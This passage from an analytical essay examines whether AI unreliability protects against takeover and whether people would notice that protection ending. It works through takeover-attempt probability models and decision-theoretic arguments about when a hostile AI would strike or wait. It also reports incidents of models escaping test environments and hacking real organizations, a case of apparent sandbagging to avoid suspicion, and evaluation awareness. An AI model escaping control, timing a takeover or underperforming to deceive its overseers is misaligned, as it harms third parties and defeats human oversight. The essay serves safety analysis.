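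- The system has unlimited time. With p at 2% and d at 1%, it would need about 34 attempts on average before it either succeeded or people stopped it. If it had time for only ten, its chance would be about 18% instead of 67%.
- Stopping one system ends the danger. If five companies each had such a system, and catching one did nothing about the others, a 4% chance for each would become an 18% chance that at least one succeeded.
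- A failed attempt does no lasting damage. In practice, it could still be a disaster.

The formula also assumes that the system tries as soon as it can, but a patient system might wait until it was reliable.

### How often do people catch AI's failures?

Nobody has a good estimate of d for a takeover attempt, but several incidents in 2026 show how developers handled smaller failures. The models involved were mostly trying to finish tests, and none was trying to take control.

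In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to steal the answers to a test. They were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realized, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff had noticed related behaviour about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the people on call then decided not to stop the evaluation.

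So d depends on both noticing a failure and responding effectively. If people notice 50% of failed attempts but respond effectively to only a fifth of those, d is 10%. A system with a 2% chance of success per attempt would then eventually succeed 17% of the time, compared with 4% if people responded effectively to every failure they noticed.

The OpenAI incident led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. The earliest case dated from April, according to the Center for AI Safety, but Anthropic found all three only when it reviewed its old test records in July.

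That search covered about 141,000 records of test runs but missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found it in August, about seven months after it happened. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

These cases suggest that d was low for this kind of failure, at least until the summer of 2026. A failed takeover attempt might be easier to spot because it would probably do more damage. But the models in these tests had no particular reason to hide from their developers, whereas a hostile system would have one.

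Developers can raise d once they know about a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed the release of Astra. GPT-6 Astra was already setting records on ARC-AGI-3 in September, so the delay was fairly short.

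People might also draw the wrong lesson from a failure. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that clumsy disasters will come from AI much weaker than a superintelligence, so they may not lead to measures against superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. That is a real danger, but a clumsy failure can be useful without persuading anyone about superintelligence. Anthropic's classifier, for example, will also block a capable model's escape attempt if it recognizes one.

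### Would a hostile system wait?

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that must choose between cooperating and seizing control. In the main example, the AI gets the same reward each period and values each period's reward at 99% of the one before. People have a 1% chance of shutting it down each period. Cooperating is worth about 50 periods' reward, and control is worth about 99, minus whatever the AI loses in the fight. If it would lose less than about 49 periods' reward, the AI gains by seizing control, and it should do so immediately, because waiting only gives people more chances to shut it down.

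But the model assumes that takeover attempts never fail. If a failed attempt led to shutdown and the fight did no other damage, the same AI would need more than about a 51% chance of success to gain from an attempt. Unreliability can therefore protect people by discouraging attempts as well as by making them fail.

Unreliability also gives the AI a reason to wait if its chance of success is rising. In the example two sections ago, a system whose six abilities all improved together went from a 1.6% chance of success in the second year to 53% in the sixth. If the system had a 50% chance each year of avoiding shutdown or replacement, it would do best to wait until the sixth year. If that chance were only 30%, it would do best to try in the second year, although it would almost certainly fail.

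Developers currently replace their models very quickly. Anthropic, for example, released two versions of Claude Fable within about three and a half months. A model pursuing only its own plans would have little time to wait before acting. It could wait longer if it expected its successors to pursue the same goals, because replacement would then be a much smaller setback.

Some systems might also attack too early because they misjudge their chances. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) imagines 1,000 hostile AIs that each estimate how many years they need to prepare. They actually need ten years, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident AI attacks first, usually after about four years, and its failure warns people about the rest.

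This mechanism is plausible, especially since today's models often fail to notice their own mistakes. The same weakness that would spoil an attempt could also make a system start one too soon. However, the result depends on many independent estimates. When titotal reduces the number of AIs to ten, the first attack usually comes after about seven and a half years. With only three, it has a decent chance of coming on time. A thousand copies of one model might all make much the same estimate, so they would act more like one AI than a thousand.

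A cautious system could also avoid giving any warning. Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI might spend years or decades gathering resources and influence before it acted openly. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* tells a story in which a misaligned model never tries to take over because it recognizes that it is too weak, and its developer replaces it with a stronger model that does try. The developer's leaders had resisted calls to slow down partly because there had been no major incident.

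The absence of failed takeover attempts is therefore weak evidence of safety, because we would expect it if AI systems had no wish to take over, but also if they were waiting. A failed attempt would be much stronger evidence of danger, and people are more likely to see one from a system with poor judgment.

### Does jaggedness make AI more or less dangerous?

Jaggedness is welcome partly because it keeps people involved. Morris and colleagues suggest that highly jagged systems are more likely to complement human workers, and that these systems' limitations would probably lead to more human oversight. With more even systems, companies might change little until AI became cheaper than people, and then rapidly replace workers across whole fields. Many of the people who could have noticed a problem would then leave at about the same time.

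Other people think jaggedness raises the risk because dangerous abilities arrive earlier. The two sides disagree partly because they compare jagged systems with different alternatives. Suppose a system that scores 8 out of 10 at hacking could do great harm. A jagged system that scores 8 at hacking and 2 at planning is safer than one that scores 8 at both, because it is just as good at hacking but worse at planning. But it is more dangerous than a system that scores 5 at both, which has the same average, because only the jagged system can do great harm.

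Which comparison is better depends on how developers would make AI less jagged. If they improved its weak abilities and left the strong ones alone, AI would lose some of the weaknesses that protect people. If they instead moved effort from the strong abilities to the weak ones, the dangerous strengths would arrive later.

How long unreliability would protect people also depends on what the AI does well. An AI that is excellent at writing poetry and poor at everything else gives people plenty of time. Strength at coding and AI research is more worrying because it could speed up the repair of the remaining weaknesses, leaving people less time. Coding is one of the things today's AI does best.

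Weaknesses that make a takeover harder can also cause accidents. Morris and colleagues call superhuman skill without common sense the "Golem Problem", and the Claude incidents fit this description quite well. The models were skilled enough to hack into real systems, but Anthropic found that they tended to ignore or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet. They were also willing to take harmful actions to complete a task.

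Better judgment about whether a system was real might have prevented some of these incidents, but not all of them. In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Claude also made less serious mistakes in ordinary use, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal effect.

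Weaknesses can also give people false comfort. A company that has watched its agent make silly mistakes may struggle to see it as a threat and may give it too much access. titotal thinks people would take the danger seriously after a series of increasingly strong attacks. That seems right if the attacks are obvious and far enough apart, but a weakness could disappear between one attempt and the next.

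Jaggedness probably lowers the risk of takeover from a system with a given set of strengths, as long as the system lacks something it needs to take over, but it probably raises the risk of accidents and misuse. It doesn't clearly lower the overall risk, because the strengths developers can train most easily include the ones that could do the most damage.

### Unreliable defenders

The people trying to prevent a takeover also rely on AI, which has the same weaknesses when they use it. Hugging Face detected and analysed July's intrusion largely with its own AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). People alone could not have done Anthropic's larger search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million records that a first scan had picked out.

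At this scale, if the reviewing model had wrongly flagged even one record in 10,000, people would have had to sort through about 920 false alarms to find four real incidents. A model that raised fewer alarms might have missed one of the four. Too many false alarms also make people slower to act on a real one, so an unreliable monitor can lower both parts of d.

Defenders have an important advantage because they can openly ask people to check their AI's work, while a hostile system has to hide at least part of its plan from anyone who might object. Being bad at noticing mistakes should therefore hurt a hostile system more. But this advantage shrinks when the work is too large or difficult for people to check properly.

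General AI progress could make takeover more or less likely. Suppose a new generation of models doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 2% to 4%, but better AI monitors raise the chance that people stop the AI after a failed attempt from 10% to 50%. If the AI keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped, the chance of takeover falls from 17% to 8%. Better monitoring can't offset more capable attempts indefinitely, because people can't stop the AI after more than 100% of failures, while the chance that an attempt succeeds can keep rising.

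AI could also become very good at hacking, and fairly good at defending against it, well before it could do reliable safety research. AI is fairly easy to train on parts of computer security using automatic checks, since a program can test whether a known attack still works after a repair. It is much harder to check whether a method for making future AI safe will work.

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner argues that people should push as hard as they can now to use AI for safety research, biological defence and computer security. Waiting for better models might make sense if all of AI's abilities improved together, but it is riskier if progress is jagged, because AI could end up doing these things badly.

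The main argument against this is that better general models could soon make the work obsolete. A team might spend a year building training tasks for safety research, only for the next model to do the research well without them. But losing a year's work would be less harmful than waiting for an improvement that never comes and reaching the end of the protective window without the necessary tools. Toner's advice is stronger for safety research than for computer security, where customers already pay for much of the progress.

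Toner also sees some good news for AI control, which uses other AI systems to monitor and restrict models that may not be trustworthy. If weak spots persist, people and AI will probably work together for longer, and people will have more chances to catch what the monitors miss.

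## Would anyone notice the protection ending?

People can make good use of the protective window only if they can tell when it is about to close. Much of the public evidence comes from the companies that build AI, which test new models for dangerous abilities and publish their reasons for thinking the risk is low. In 2025 Anthropic based its case largely on what its model couldn't do, but it now relies more on how its models behave and on whether staff would catch them misbehaving.

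### Safe because it can't

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In the simplest kind, an inability argument, the developer lists the ways the system could cause a catastrophe, identifies the abilities each would require, and tests for them. If the system lacks an ability that all of them require, it is safe whatever its goals are. In other safety cases, the developer accepts that the system might be able to do harm, and argues that safeguards would stop it or that it would not try to.

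Anthropic (2025) relied heavily on the model's inability in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes and couldn't reliably cover its tracks on them even when told to. The evidence included mistakes in two- and three-digit arithmetic and attempts to receive payments at account numbers the model had made up. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4 was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

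Unreliability helped this argument because a model that often fails at complex work would probably fail at sabotage too, and it would fail visibly enough for staff to notice and add safeguards. Anthropic found this much less reassuring for harm that takes only one action.

### What newer reports rely on

Anthropic expected to need stronger evidence for later models, and its reports have changed accordingly. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case on sabotage with experience of earlier models and the incentives in training, then presents tests of how the model behaves. In April, Anthropic listed monitoring and security controls among the safeguards for Claude Mythos Preview, and rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than before.

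The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still begins with an inability claim, but a narrower one, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities." A model might manage a complex harmful task, but probably not without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic also argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that it would probably limit the damage. Those arguments depend on the claim about covert capabilities, because a clean record is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden its misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

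Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, says the company now rates the risk as low instead of very low because the incidents in its cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

Inability still matters a great deal for two other risks, new biological weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 argues that the model's remaining weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce biological experts. It also describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers."

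Anthropic took a similar approach to Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's biology exercises, in which teams of people worked with the model. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment." But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but he asks what score would have crossed it and doubts that these exercises will identify the first dangerous model in advance.

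Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision on AI research. In September, Anthropic's test was whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's overall speed-up is a factor of about 1.9, which puts AI's own contribution at about 1.7, just short of the threshold. But METR's range was wide enough that Anthropic may already have crossed it. In a separate review of the model, METR (2026) judged it unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully, though with some uncertainty.

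Inability arguments also stop working when the tests become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis of the report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated, which made the company less confident that the risk was low. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The same blog mentions a gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks that lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it.

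### How a measured weakness can mislead

A test may not bring out everything a model can do, partly because of luck. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its tries, the chance that n tries all fail is:

chance of seeing no success = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a true success rate of 14% would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Twenty failures are therefore weak evidence of inability if thousands of copies will later run.

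Better prompts can also reveal more ability. In its 2025 report, Anthropic had little confidence that it had drawn out Opus 4's full skill at sabotage, and thought more work on prompts might noticeably improve the results. New software can do the same after a model's release, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. A developer that tests a model only once, with one set of tools, therefore learns little about what the model will do with later ones.

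The published evidence may also describe an older model. Anthropic gathered most of the evidence for its pilot report by 20 August 2025 and finished the report on 26 October. By then it had newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that the report didn't cover. METR recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, nearly seven weeks before publishing them. Anthropic's August report does cover an unreleased model, called Model 2, so outsiders at least know that the strongest model isn't always on sale.

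A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models can sometimes do this when told to, but as of January there was no evidence of models doing it spontaneously. A possible case appeared in April. *Overview*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, describes the model using leaked answers to get suspiciously accurate results, then submitting a worse result to look less suspicious. Nobody had asked the model to do worse, though this is far from hiding an ability to take over.

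Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking Opus 4's unreliability was genuine. Training had pushed hard for reliability, which would make faking difficult. A scheming model that looked unreliable would also be given less access, which would hinder its scheming. And Opus 4 fitted a gradual trend, so if it was faking, models must have switched suddenly from being unreliable to pretending to be. These are good arguments for 2025. The access argument is weaker if a model does badly only on tests of dangerous abilities, since it could still be useful at work. The argument from gradual progress is weaker whenever a new model improves abruptly.

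### Does the model know it is a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, tests of its behaviour become less informative, and newer safety arguments depend on those tests.

AISI published figures on this in December, alongside its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of the runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

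The figure doesn't show that the model can tell a test from real work, because a model that always wondered whether it was being tested would also score close to 100%. In July's incidents, Claude models misread evidence that they were on the real internet. But in an earlier study that included Mythos Preview, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from records of real use when asked to.

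It is even harder to find out whether the suspicion changes what a model does. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during behavioural tests and found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The results would look too good if a model became more cautious in tests, but might look too bad if it treated a test as a harmless game.

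Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should be able to look inside models, because output-only tests for deception are becoming less reliable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* favors relying less on pre-release tests and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorization. That seems sensible, but monitoring is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

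### Why the worst ability is a late signal

AI progress looks very fast to someone who judges it by the best work, but slow to someone who judges it by the silliest mistakes, because every model so far still makes some. Coey's *On Jaggedness* argues that worst-case performance is a lagging indicator, meaning it changes only after the thing people care about has changed.

Suppose a system's best ability is four standard deviations above the human average and rises by two a year, while its worst is two below and rises by one a year. After two years, the worst ability reaches the human average and the best is eight standard deviations above it.

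Coey also expects people to build new sequences of tasks out of the things AI does well. A system could then work independently for long stretches without its worst ability improving, because none of the tasks would require that ability.

For a takeover, the weakest ability that the attempt needs is a much better signal than the weakest ability overall. But human level is still the wrong threshold for a warning. In the earlier O-ring example, the uneven system reached a 50% chance of success when its weak ability worked only 53% of the time, and a skilled person might do far better than that at the same task.

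### Would a clear warning come in time?

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan debated how much warning people would get. Narayanan expected gradual progress because agents would have to learn most jobs inside real organizations, where experience takes time to collect. If no warning came, he thought the most likely reason would be that people hadn't measured the right things.

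Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own research, while releasing products just good enough to keep investors interested. Outsiders would see little of the progress until the companies had a far more general system. She also suspected that unreliability came from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing mistakes and learning from little data. Once those reached human level, reliability might improve quickly, without years of fixing each weakness separately.

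Narayanan accepted that the gap between ability and reliability could close fast, but thought it unlikely. Narayanan argued that demanding costly precautions without observable evidence is the same kind of argument as warning that aliens might land tomorrow. Cotra proposed watching how much authority AI companies give AI internally. In Cotra's view, it would be a warning sign if AI systems were leading teams, deciding what to buy and moving large sums of money. Narayanan agreed that this would be strong evidence and supported rules to make it visible.

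They also disagreed about whether to rely on models being unable to cause harm. Narayanan would assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and build defences that work anyway. Otherwise, he argued, people will have had no practice with smaller versions of the problem when a safeguard fails. Cotra wasn't sure that practice would be enough, because powerful misaligned systems might cooperate against the defenders.

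Progress since then has been closer to what Cotra feared. Agents improved faster than even she forecast, and companies now use them heavily for AI research. But companies have kept selling strong models, so the public has seen much more than in her scenario. The break-ins of 2026 were also the kind of small early failure Narayanan expected. METR's October assessment of Anthropic, though heavily redacted, provides part of the view inside companies that both Cotra and Narayanan wanted.

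### What could people track?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still supervise it. It emphasizes the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The table lists some of these measures alongside two that track the weaknesses directly.

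| What to track | What a change could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest abilities a takeover needs | Which weaknesses are disappearing, and how fast | Abilities nobody listed, and help from tools or people |
| 99% reliability on long tasks | Whether agents could carry out a long plan unsupervised | Messy work that no program can score |
| AI alone against people working with AI | Whether people still add anything to research | Work that doesn't fit into a test |
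| AI's part in high-stakes research decisions | Whether staff rely on its judgment | Whether that judgment is any good |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much access it already has | Whether it could misuse that access successfully |
| Defects in AI's work, grouped by how closely people checked it | How much checking the work still needs | Mistakes that nobody found |
| Attempts by AI to undermine research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Attempts that nobody detected |
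| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Other reasons for the change, such as chip prices |

The jaggedness index would be a poor substitute for the first row, because it can rise or fall without any change in the abilities that matter. Measuring high reliability directly takes many trials. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row. That is practical for one-minute questions but not for month-long projects, so any reliability figure for very long tasks will depend on extrapolation.

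Chan and colleagues recommend combining measures because each can mislead. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers, so computing is 80% of the total. If chip prices double, that share rises to 89% even though AI has taken over no new work. A rising share would be stronger evidence that AI was taking over work if the company were also employing fewer researchers and letting AI make more of the important decisions. If defects in AI's work were also increasing, the company would be handing over control faster than the quality of the work justified.

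Permission lists and records of AI's role in major decisions are among the easiest of these measures to start with, and they don't depend on how well a model performs in a test. Companies may not want to publish them, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with totals for the whole industry.

Reports would also have to come often. Anthropic's August report covered six months, from February to July. In about that time, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software rose from 0.5% to 63%. System cards fill some of the gap between reports, but the public usually sees them when a model goes on sale, which may be weeks after the company's own researchers start using the model.
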